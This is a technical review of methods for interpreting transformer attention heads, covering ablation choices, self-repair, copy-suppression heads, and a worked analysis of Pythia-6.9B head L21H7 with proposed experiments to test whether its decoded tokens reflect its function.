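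Bair and colleagues suggest these heads are for "knowledge-based multiple-choice" questions. The three unaffected benchmarks also offer fixed options, so the heads' role must be narrower than choosing among options in general.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found the same confusion in heads that researchers had often credited with representing a concept. They tested seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, using open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple-choice questions. To find causally important heads, they scrambled the examples in a prompt, inserted each head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much this restored the right answer.

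The summed outputs of the top heads clustered more by prompt format than by relation. When Opiełka and colleagues added the antonym vector from open-ended English prompts to Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of "sweet" as the opposite of "salty" rose by 56 percentage points. Adding the antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. They also looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. In each of four models, at most four of the top 20 heads of this kind were also among the top 20 causal heads.

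A researcher can separate the two explanations by asking about every category in every question format. A domain effect should appear for organizations in both open-ended and multiple-choice questions, whereas a format effect should appear in all the multiple-choice questions, whatever their subject.

### Direct and total effects

Direct logit attribution measures only a head's direct effect. An ablation measures the total effect, which also includes how the later layers respond.

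Measuring a head's direct effect and measuring its total effect can assign it different domains. A head in an early layer might add nothing to any company's logit but mark a word as a product, so that a later head looks up the maker. Its direct effect on organizations would be zero, but its total effect would be large. A head can also write a company's name strongly while later layers remove most of it. Category results based on direct contributions, such as those for L21H7 in Pythia-6.9B, therefore don't show how much the final answers depend on the head.

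### Four ways to change a head

The size of a total effect also depends on what replaces the head's output. The invented head from the first section added 3.36 to the logit of "shoes" after "Nike makes new". Suppose that its average output over many texts would add 3.00, and its output on "Rolex makes new" would add 0.50. Leaving aside the response of later layers, four common interventions give four answers:

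| Intervention | Replacement | Left for "shoes" | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | 0 | 3.36 |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output | 3.00 | 0.36 |
| Patching | The head's output on "Rolex makes new" | 0.50 | 2.86 |
| Uniform attention | The same values, weighted equally | 2.00 | 1.36 |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation around that average, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. A head that writes nearly the same vector on every text can therefore appear important under zero ablation but unimportant under mean ablation. When testing which domain a head affects, the choice of texts used to compute the average also matters. If they are all questions about organizations, mean ablation preserves whatever the head writes on every such question.

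Patching usually suits questions about domains best, because the researcher chooses what differs between the two inputs. Here the effect of 2.86 comes from replacing Nike with Rolex. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses uniform attention, which removes only the head's selective attention and leaves the OV matrix unchanged. Scaling the attention to selected tokens, as Maka and colleagues did for translation, is a finer version of the same test. A small effect from either shows that it mattered little which tokens the head attended to, but the head's output may still matter.

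The methods can also give different results about which head matters. In one experiment on Gemma-2-2B, zeroing L12H3 cut the activation of a sparse-autoencoder feature for repeated tokens by 57%, which suggested that this head drove the feature. But replacing the head's output with its average (mean ablation) raised the activation by 7%. The largest change under mean ablation was a 14% increase from L12H2, which had almost no effect when zeroed. For a different feature, ablating L12H6 reduced the activation by about 30% with either method. The experiment covers one layer and measures feature activations instead of the model's answers, but it is a good reason to run at least two methods before concluding that a particular head is responsible.

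Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to see why such disagreements arise. They pair each prompt with one from the opposite class, such as a true and a false statement, and look at how strongly a single direction in the model is active on each. If the activation is $a$ on the prompt and $a'$ on its partner, setting it to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

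A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 swaps them. Suppose the activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −4 on the true statement, far beyond a swap, and +4 on the false one, which strengthens the signal the ablation was meant to remove. Setting it to a dataset mean of 4 gives the intended dose of 0 on both. But on a pair with activations of 4.6 and 4.4, the same mean gives doses of −5 and +5. Most of their experiments concern individual neurons, but setting a head's output along any one direction to a fixed value raises the same problem.

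A simpler error is to ablate the wrong thing. Huang found existing code that zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after $W_O$ had mixed the heads. The resulting effects correlated at only 0.06 with those of a correct ablation, and the two lists of top-five heads did not overlap.

### Self-repair

Later layers often compensate for an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on factual prompts. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured every later layer's direct effect on the score of the model's top answer. After they ablated layer 18, for example, the attention in layer 20 contributed more than before, and some MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation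 was therefore smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation also disrupts everything that depended on the missing output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that later layers also compensate when individual heads are ablated, and on ordinary pretraining text.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the damage later components repair, using indirect object identification in six Pythia models. They zeroed heads that retrieve the right name and split the result exactly:

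$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution they removed and $H$ is the fall in the margin. $R$ comes from copy-suppression heads, which attend back to the name the model is about to predict and lower its score, so they have less to suppress once the retrieval heads are gone. $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ comes from the final normalization. They also reran the test while holding the copy-suppression heads and the main backup heads at their original outputs:

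| Model | Contribution removed ($D$) | Fall in margin ($H$) | Fall with both groups held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, ablation alone would suggest that the retrieval heads do nothing. In Pythia-6.9B, the margin fell by about two thirds of the removed contribution. This figure applies to groups of heads on one template-based task, so it can't be used as a correction factor for a single head on questions about organizations.

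"Repair" may be a misleading word for some of this. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that the compensating parts already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that ablation gives them less to oppose. In four models, they varied how strongly they intervened on the main true-or-false directions and measured 81 later directions. The contributions of 68 changed roughly linearly with the strength of the intervention, and 52 of those opposed the signal. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-related heads they could test also changed roughly linearly, and all seven opposed the signal.

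*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar opposition without any ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, and it reversed more when the researchers scaled up the previous layer's output. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, and the researchers did not test Pythia.

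This kind of opposition can distort comparisons between categories. If a head contributes equally to questions about organizations and people, but later layers oppose it more strongly on people, ablation will show a larger effect on organizations. Measuring the direct and total effects in each category would show the difference in opposition.

### Content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads

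Even a well-controlled domain effect doesn't show whether the head responds to the particular things mentioned in the prompt or to the relation between them. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, separated these possibilities with everyday reasoning questions, such as where a painting is after Ali turns around.

For each question they wrote three variants that changed only the content and three that changed the relation. Changing "The painting is North of Ali" to "The mountain is North of Ali" doesn't affect the correct answer, but changing "North" to "South" reverses it. They then estimated how much the margin on the original question would change if a head's output were replaced with its output on each variant. They classified a head as content-sensitive if the average change was larger for content variants than for relation variants, and as abstraction-sensitive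 if it was smaller. To cover many models, they made these estimates with direct logit attribution. They report that the estimates agreed closely with real ablations.

Next they zeroed increasing numbers of the top heads of each type, up to half of all heads, and compared the results with five random selections of heads. They mainly measured how well the model's margins tracked the accuracy of human participants, who were also swayed by content. When told that coffee was on the table while Ali turned on the stove, 79% of participants realised that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% realised this about stew in the same situation.

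In Gemma-4-12B, removing even a few content-sensitive heads made the model's answers less like people's. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than removing random ones. The pattern held across the 15 models analysed. Removing content-sensitive heads also caused the largest drop in the models' margins on the correct answers.

However, the random heads did not come from matching layers, and the content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers. Early heads such as L1H29 in Llama-3.1-8B can damage almost any task, so some of the gap may be due to depth. The scores are also signed averages, so a head whose response to a change of content raises the margin on some questions and lowers it on others can score near zero, like the head in the invented table of categories.

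The same design could narrow down a domain effect on organizations, as long as the content variants keep the same correct answer. For "The iPhone is made by", a researcher could replace "iPhone" with "MacBook", which leaves the answer as Apple, or replace "is made by" with "is used for", which changes the answer. A head that responds mainly to the first swap is tracking the kind of product, even if every question in its domain asks for a company.

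## A worked case: heads whose tokens do not match the domain they affect

Campregher and colleagues came across L21H7 while studying how a language model chooses between a fact it learned in training and a false statement in its prompt. Three earlier studies had found heads that push the answer toward the fact or toward the false statement, but disagreed about what those heads do. Campregher and colleagues reran and extended that work on Pythia-6.9B and on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads.

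### Three accounts of the same competition

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) uses prompts that state a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then ask for that country's capital. Over almost 63,000 such prompts, Pythia-1.4B gave the false city 26% of the time and the true one 43%. Yu and colleagues used direct logit attribution to find a "memory head", L15H7, that favoured the true city. Multiplying its value vectors by −0.7 raised the share of false cities to 86.2% and lowered the share of true ones to 4%.

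The opposite change was harder to produce. Scaling the head up raised the share of true cities to only 50%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry in three other architectures, where copying is easy to induce but restoring recall is more fragile.

L15H7's weights decoded to geographical words, and its influence was mostly limited to geography. On CounterFact, a dataset of facts about many subjects, the same intervention reduced both true and false answers and produced more invalid ones. Yu and colleagues concluded that the head carries one kind of knowledge, not a general tendency toward true answers. They also tested another memory head, which gave similar results on capitals, although its decoded tokens were harder to interpret.

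Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, built their prompts from CounterFact. One example is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They kept only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement and whose answers were single tokens, and sampled 10,000 prompts for each model. For each head, they decoded the output at the last position and subtracted the true answer's logit from the false (counterfactual) one's:

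$$\Delta_{\text{cofa}} = \ell_{\text{false}} - \ell_{\text{true}}$$

A positive difference means that the head favours the false answer. A head can have a negative difference without recalling the fact. For example, a head that lowers "Google" by 0.9 and "Apple" by 0.1 has a difference of −0.8, so it counts as supporting the fact even though it lowers both names.

In GPT-2, the false answer beat the true one on 96% of prompts. Heads L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 pushed strongly towards the false answer, while L10H7 and L11H10 supplied about 70% of all the push against it. All six heads attended mainly to the false answer. L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the true answer by lowering the false answer's logit, by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, and they contributed less to the true answer than the average for their layers.

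Ortu and colleagues then multiplied one attention weight in each of these two heads by five: the weight from the last position to the false answer. True answers rose from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8 raised them from 30% to about 50%. (L21H8 is a neighbour of L21H7, which was not one of the heads they strengthened.)

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2's L10H7 on ordinary web text instead of a single task. They found that it mainly performs copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, such as a second "love" after "All's fair in love and", the head attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

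The weights support this description. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. On the QK side, McDougall and colleagues paired a query containing the model's prediction of a token with keys for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the predicted token.

To measure how much of the head this explains, they removed everything else it does. From each source token they kept only the part of the output that lowers that token's own logit, and only if the token was among the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They compared this with mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect:

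$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

Each $D$ is the average KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the ablation, which measures how far the probabilities moved. The result was 76.9%. McDougall and colleagues conclude from related experiments that a component can seem to serve one task while following a more general rule. They also found copy suppression in Pythia models, though it was weaker there.

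### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies

If the heads that favour true answers specifically suppress falsehoods, strengthening them should do no harm when the prompt states the truth, but if they suppress copying in general, it should make the model avoid the right answer. Campregher and colleagues tested this by replacing each false statement with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by".

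| | GPT-2 | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads strengthened | L10H7, L11H10 | L17H28, L20H18, L21H8 |
| True answers after a false statement, unmodified | 4% | 30% |
| True answers after a false statement, attention × 5 | about 50% | about 50% |
| True answers after a true statement, attention × 10 | under 70% | under 70% |

The share of true answers after a true statement fell steadily as the multiplier increased. At ×5, which had helped GPT-2 so much on false statements, the share was already below 90%. When Pythia-6.9B missed the true answer at ×10, it mostly produced "the" or "also", so it was avoiding the repetition without favoring another company or city. Campregher and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress copying in general.

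The drop at ×5 is better evidence than the drop at ×10, part of which could be plain disruption. The researchers multiply the weight after the softmax, so a head that gave the stated answer a weight of 0.6 now gives it 6, far above the normal maximum of 1. Strengthening random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 had little effect up to ×10, but that control used false statements.

Suppressing a false answer also doesn't supply the true one. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the answer, as "Apple A5" does for a question about its maker. At ×10, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others, where 45% of its answers were neither the true nor the false one. About five in six of its true answers therefore came from prompts that contained the answer. Only 29% of Pythia-6.9B's prompts did, and on the rest, strengthening the heads raised true answers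 from about 30% to about 40%. The larger model therefore probably recalls some true answers once the false one is suppressed.

The effects of changing the prompt's wording also fit copy suppression. Replacing "Redefine" with nine other openings, such as "New fact", did not change which answer GPT-2's main heads supported. The best multiplier was 10 when the prompt's two sentences had the same structure and 5 when their structures differed. Matching sentences give induction heads a clearer pattern to continue, so there is more copying to counteract.

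In another replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Wiegman and colleagues (2025) disagree, describing the same heads as "copy regulators" that penalise the copying of false statements and reward the copying of true ones. A more direct check than strengthening a head tenfold would be to leave the attention weights alone, put a true statement in the prompt, and see whether each head raises or lowers the repeated answer.

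### Sorting the prompts by category

Copy suppression, as McDougall and colleagues describe it, applies to almost any word. To test whether the heads still affect some domains more than others, Campregher and colleagues matched the sentence patterns in CounterFact to those in ParaRel, the dataset CounterFact was built from. GPT-4o assigned a category to the subject and the answer of each pattern, and the researchers checked the categories by hand. They then averaged each head's $\Delta_{\text{cofa}}$ within each category.

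One comparison in GPT-2 used sets of 124 prompts that differed only in the category of the subject or only in the category of the answer. Changing the answer's category altered the heads' contributions much more than changing the subject's. This is expected if the heads attend to the stated answer and raise or lower its score, since the subject of the question then matters only indirectly. The strength of the main heads varied between categories, but none switched between raising and lowering the answer's score.

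Pythia-6.9B showed much larger differences between its three categories (locations, languages and organizations). Some heads had a strong effect in one category and almost none in another. L18H10 and L24H5 supported the false answer in some categories and the true one in others. Their average differences over the whole dataset were 0.00 and 0.03, so a ranking by overall effect would have missed both. L24H5's contribution, though, had a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts.

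Campregher and colleagues suggest that heads specialise more as models grow, but note that this needs testing on several sizes of one model family. In another replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski and colleagues (2025) found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. This counts against a simple effect of size, because Llama 3.1 8B is larger than Pythia-6.9B.

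### Six heads and their decoded tokens

Campregher and colleagues next decoded the singular directions of six Pythia-6.9B heads, expecting the words to corroborate the category results:

| Head | Effect on the competition | Decoded tokens | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L20H18 | Strongest support for the true answer, on locations and languages | Locations and languages | Yes |
| L21H7 | Supports the true answer on organizations, much more weakly than L20H18 | Food, clothing and hobbies | No |
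| L19H31 | Supports the false answer on locations and languages | Some US geography; also "aluminum", "algae", "almond" | Partly |
| L16H17 | Supports the false answer on organizations | Hard to interpret, no geography | Unclear |
| L15H17 | Strongest support for the false answer, in all categories | Mostly low-level grammar | No domain to match |
| L24H5 | Supports the false answer on locations and the true one on languages | Places, nearly all in English-speaking Commonwealth countries | Subject only |

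They regard these lists as further support for domain-dependent heads. L20H18's list does support that reading, but the other five offer little support. L16H17's list contains no geography, which is compatible with a role in organizations, but also with many other roles.

The words listed for L24H5 only partly match its function. They are about places, and the head affects questions about places and languages, but they don't explain why its effect reverses between the two. The head might copy the names of countries and suppress the names of languages. It might instead favour a few English-speaking countries and their language regardless of what the prompt states, in which case the sign of its effect would depend on how often those words are the true answer in each category. Comparing the head's output on individual prompts would distinguish these possibilities.

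The researchers judged the themes by eye, and these judgments can be uncertain. For L19H31, they describe "aluminum", "algae" and "almond" as organic and non-organic materials, but all three words begin with "al", so the direction may encode spelling instead. A direction for that spelling would also rank "Alabama" and "Alaska" highly, which a reader could easily mistake for a theme of American geography.

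The analysis also included no comparison with other heads. If a large share of Pythia-6.9B's 1,024 heads decode to place names, finding place names in a head that affects locations is weak evidence of a connection. Someone could estimate how often such matches occur by chance by labeling the token lists mixed with lists from random heads, without knowing which head each list came from.

### Which side of the matrix the words come from

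The words for L21H7 could describe what the head reads or what it writes, and the paper's notation leaves this open. Campregher and colleagues write the decomposition as

$$W_O W_V = U S V$$

and decode the rows of $V$. Taken literally, with the product in this order acting on column vectors, $V$ contains the directions that the head reads. But Yu and colleagues, who also took the technique from Millidge and Black, say that the right singular vectors represent what the head writes, which is correct when the product is $W_V W_O$ and acts on row vectors.

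$V$ is more likely to be the write side. Campregher and colleagues extracted the heads' outputs with TransformerLens, a library that stores weights for use with row vectors. Multiplying a Pythia-6.9B head's stored matrices in the printed order would give a 128 by 128 matrix, whose singular vectors would be too short to decode into tokens. If they took the weights from the same library, they must have reversed the order or transposed the matrices. Reversing the order makes $V$ the write side, but transposing both matrices makes it the read side, so only their code or a new decomposition can confirm which side it is.

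It is also unclear which matrix turns the directions into words. The formula uses $E$, the usual symbol for the embedding, but the text describes the vectors as "unembedded". Unlike GPT-2, Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so using the wrong one can change the list of words.

If the words come from the read side, there may be no mismatch. The vector at a company's name probably contains information about what the company sells, so a head could detect Nike by clothing and Nestlé by food, then write something that changes the scores of company names. Food, clothing and hobbies would be sensible inputs for such a head. If the words come from the write side, L21H7 writes towards words that don't answer the question, and its effect on organizations is still unexplained.

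### How strong the evidence for a mismatch is

L21H7's effect is small compared with L20H18's. Campregher and colleagues selected some of their Pythia heads because they varied between categories in an interesting way, but with 1,024 heads to choose from, a few will vary by chance. They do not report whether the selected heads showed the same differences on a separate set of prompts.

The categories may also differ in ways other than subject matter. Ortu and colleagues found that the true answer won more often when it was similar in meaning to the false one. In Pythia-6.9B, it won almost 45% of the time among the most similar pairs, compared with 30% overall. Yu and colleagues found that how often a country or city appears in the training data affects which answer wins. If false organizations resemble the true ones less than false languages resemble true languages, or if their names appear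 less often in the training data, a head could contribute differently to the two categories without being specialized for a domain.

For a copy-suppression head, the variation across categories could also come from earlier heads. Such a head acts when earlier layers predict a copy, so it will do more in any category where the model copies more confidently. Matching prompts by how strongly the model predicts the false answer just before layer 21 would remove this difference.

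The domain effect is a direct contribution to the logits. Campregher and colleagues did not strengthen or ablate L21H7, and they list as a limitation that they did not repeat the strengthening experiments by category for any head. Locations and languages are also closely related, so the comparison is nearly between two domains, organizations and everything else. The evidence makes L21H7 worth investigating but does not establish that it is an organization head.

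### An experiment for L21H7

The most informative next step is to split the head's measured effect by singular direction, using the same prompts. With the notation of the earlier sections, and leaving aside bias terms and normalization, the difference at the last position $i$ is

$$\Delta_{\text{cofa}} = \sum_k \sigma_k \Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j u_k\Big)\, v_k^{\top}(w_{\text{false}} - w_{\text{true}})$$

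where $w_{\text{false}}$ and $w_{\text{true}}$ are the unembedding vectors of the two answers. Each term gives one direction's contribution to the competition. A researcher can average the terms over the organization prompts and see whether the directions that decode to food, clothing and hobbies contribute most of the total.

They could do so even though no company appears in their lists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clothing direction scores "shoes" at 6, "jacket" at 5.5, "Nike" at 2 and "Google" at −1. The prompt contains the false claim that Google makes a certain shoe, and the head writes 0.3 units along this direction. "Nike" gains 0.6 and "Google" loses 0.3, so $\Delta_{\text{cofa}}$ is −0.9 and the head supports the true answer. The top of the list would still contain only clothes, because thousands of words may score above "Nike". The mismatch would be real in this case,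 because the head would affect companies through a direction that mainly represents clothing.

If other directions contribute most of the effect, the decoding was poor because the list described parts of the head that matter little for these questions. The researcher should then decode the directions that do matter, on both sides and at both signs. To confirm either result causally, the researcher would delete the themed directions from the OV matrix, run new organization prompts, and compare the change with the change from deleting other directions that contribute equally large vectors to the head's output.

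However, singular directions may be the wrong units for this head. An idealised copy-suppression head would lower every word it attends to by the same amount. Its nonzero singular values would all be equal, so the choice of directions within its subspace would be arbitrary, and any themes in the token lists would not be evidence of what the head does. L21H7 could be closer to this case than its readable lists would lead us to expect. To test this, we could pass each company's name through the OV matrix and check whether the head lowers that name more than other names. A version of the ablation that McDougall and colleagues used for L10H7 could then measure how much of L21H7's effect on organizations remains when only this suppression is left.

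Finally, the prompts should include true and false answers from different categories, as Campregher and colleagues also recommend. In the existing prompts, a false company always competes with a true company, so they can't show whether the head's effect depends on the category of the word in the prompt or the category of the right answer. A prompt stating that the capital of Poland is Google would separate the two. If L21H7 also lowers "Google" there, its effect depends on the company name it reads, even when the question has nothing to do with organizations.

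## Testing whether decoded tokens describe what the head does

L21H7's words about food, clothing and hobbies could come from weights that have little effect on real text. Or the head might apply the same operation to whatever content it attends to, which would make any theme in its words incidental. It might instead write a signal that later layers use but that no word describes well. These explanations predict different experimental results, so researchers can test them.

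### Large weights with little effect

A head's table of token pairs, $M = E\,W_{OV}\,U$, has far more entries than the head has weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies the consequences in a one-layer model with four heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Each head's table has almost 17 million entries, but its value and output matrices hold only 32,768 numbers, so training can't set each entry independently. Raising the entry for a useful pair also shifts the entries for other pairs whose vectors point in similar directions.

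Turner and colleagues define interference weights as connections through the residual stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They looked for these weights by writing out every connection between tokens, positions, MLP features and output logits. This expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights, which they scored in two ways.

Effectiveness estimates how far the model's predictions would move if a researcher removed the weight. For a weight $w$ that connects an attended token to an output token $j$, it is

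$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the head's total attention to the attended token, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to $j$, and the average is over a large sample of text. A large weight scores low if the head rarely attends to its source, or if the rest of the model gives $j$ almost no probability.

Helpfulness measures how much the loss rises, on average, without the weight. The loss is the negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next:

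$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}[j \text{ comes next}]\right]$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives "Nike" an attention weight of 0.5. Its table links "Nike" to "algae" with a weight of 4 and to "shoes" with a weight of 3, so "algae" ranks higher. But the model gives "algae" a probability of 0.00001 in these contexts and "shoes" a probability of 0.2. The effectiveness is 0.00002 for "algae" and 0.18 for "shoes", 9,000 times as much. Removing the "shoes" weight raises the loss by 1.33 when "shoes" comes next and lowers it by 0.17 when another word does. The weight therefore reduces the average loss if "shoes" comes next more than about 11% of the time.

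The clearest real case is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model has to complete with "E" after the token "IN". On the direct path from the current token to the output, the largest weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and its small effect makes the predictions worse. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" and "E" at the top. This path bypasses the attention heads, but Turner and colleagues also sampled weights that run through the heads and found the same overall relation between effectiveness and helpfulness.

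Large weights can be helpful or misleading. One feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters, which were helpful. Another feature, which responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, had its largest weights on Arabic script. The size of the weights alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss, initially 3.38, by only about 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. A very low score is therefore a good reason to ignore a weight, but a middling score doesn't show that the weight is useful.

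If this explains L21H7's words, deleting its themed directions, as already proposed, should barely change the model's predictions. The researcher should run this test on general text as well as on questions about organizations. If deletion changes predictions about recipes but not about companies, the directions describe something the head does, but not the source of its effect on organizations. Deletion is safer than the effectiveness formula because the formula gives only an estimate even in the one-layer model, where a head reads token embeddings directly. L21H7 reads vectors that earlier layers have changed, and later layers process what it writes.

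### One operation on any content

A copy-suppression head makes the model less likely to predict almost any word the head attends to, so a theme in its decoded words may be weak evidence of its function. The answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5, which earlier work found using multiple-choice questions, may be a similar case. Luger and colleagues used a broader range of text to trace which features this head matched and which it moved. In every example they examined, its OV circuit copied the content stored at the attended token.

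The examples differed in the QK circuit. On a multiple-choice question, a query feature indicating that the model was about to answer matched a key feature for the correct answer. The head also matched such pairs in a sentiment-labeling task and in a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the key features marked some content as relevant, and the query features indicated that the model was about to produce it. A researcher who tested only quizzes would find a strong effect in that domain, but the head's OV weights need not decode to tokens about quizzes.

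However, the examples activated entirely different features. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice questions was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore have one behaviour, or several that happen to follow the same template. Luger and colleagues looked for clusters in its queries, keys and outputs by plotting the directions in which they varied most, and found one continuous cloud. This is only weak evidence for a single behaviour, because separate behaviours can differ along directions that the plot omits.

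They got better evidence by passing features through the head's key weights. Suppose a "correct option" feature is (1, 0) in the residual stream and a "sentiment label" feature is (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. If the key weights are

$$W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ 1 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix},$$

the two keys are (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and their cosine is 0.92. Any query that matches one of them will nearly always match the other, so the head hardly distinguishes the two kinds of content. In the real head, the features whose keys lay closest to that of "correct answer" were mostly not about multiple-choice questions, but they also marked relevant content. They were almost orthogonal to it in the residual stream. The query side showed the same pattern. For comparison, the researchers took a feature for years in a head that has several separate behaviours, and there the most strongly connected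 features were all about years.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and their description of the behaviour is too vague to be proved wrong, since "relevant content" could fit almost anything a model repeats. With a precise description, they could check every example in the dataset for exceptions.

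Interference weights are another reason for caution. If the quiz query and the sentiment key never occur together, the connection between them has no effect on real text, however large it is. The similar keys show that the head would treat both kinds of content alike if both appeared in the same context, but not that the model uses the head for one purpose.

If the one-operation explanation is right, the head should have the same effect on whatever content the researcher substitutes. For L21H7, the researcher could replace the company in the false statement with a city, a language or an invented name, and measure whether the head lowers the new word as much as it lowered the company. The prompts should again match in how strongly earlier layers predict a repeat. If the head lowers every kind of word equally, the domain effect reflects which questions call for the operation. If it lowers only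 companies, or only words related to food and clothing, the content matters and the decoded words deserve more weight.

### Signals for later layers

A head can also write information that isn't about words. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) found five heads in GPT-2 small (L1H2, L1H3, L1H8, L1H10 and L2H7) that write the current token's position in the text.

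They found these heads by predicting each head's output from its average behaviour. The prediction combines the average attention between each pair of token types with the average vector the head moves from each type, and it ignores word order. All five were among the seven heads whose outputs differed most from the prediction. After the researchers subtracted each head's average output for the current token, a smooth function of position explained 90–99% of the remaining variance.

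Three of the five heads attend mainly to the start-of-text token, so they would look like idle attention sinks in a list of attended tokens. The value at that token is always the same and can't carry information about the current position. But the amount of attention it receives varies smoothly with the current position, which explains 91% to almost 100% of the variation. Each head therefore writes a fixed vector whose strength depends on position, plus smaller contributions from nearby tokens.

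GPT-2 already adds a learned position vector to every token's embedding, so the heads might only have been amplifying it. Adler and colleagues found that they mostly write along new directions. To test whether later layers use this second code, they removed a 20-dimensional subspace from the heads' outputs and left the original position vectors in place:

| What they removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
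| The position subspace, from the position-writing heads | 0.0117 |
| The same subspace, from layer-1 heads that do not write position into it | 0.0003 |
| A random 20-dimensional subspace | 0.0011 |

The random control is weaker than it looks because the position subspace held 88% of the variance in the heads' combined output, whereas 20 random dimensions out of 768 would typically hold less than 3%. Part of the difference may therefore come from how much of the output the researchers removed. Even so, the original position vectors did not make up for the loss, and attention patterns changed most in layer 2 heads, which suggests that those heads read the new code.

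The loss rose most on tokens inside numbers, by 0.028. It rose by 0.016 on tokens that begin a word and by 0.002 on punctuation, and fell by 0.006 on tokens that continue a word. The heads' outputs need not decode to digits, though these results alone might lead someone to call them number heads. The unembedding would also return a ranked list of tokens for a direction that encodes position, and that list need not contain numbers.

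Adler and colleagues found no such group of early heads in Gemma-2-2B. That model represents position by rotating queries and keys, so the values carry no absolute position. Pythia also uses rotation, so L21H7 is unlikely to write position this way, though it could write other signals.

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) gives an earlier example from indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a task where the model should answer with the name that the prompt doesn't repeat. A mover head, L9H9, copies a name to the output, and four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 reduce its attention to the repeated name.

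To find what passes between them, Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly a later head's QK matrix responds to each singular direction that an inhibition head writes. For a write direction $v_k$ of length 1 and a later matrix $W$, their composition score simplifies to

$$\frac{\lVert v_k^{\top} W \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert_F}$$

where the denominator corrects for the overall size of $W$. Scores for whole heads were too noisy to use, and pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. Scores for single directions were much clearer. One direction of L8H6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head.

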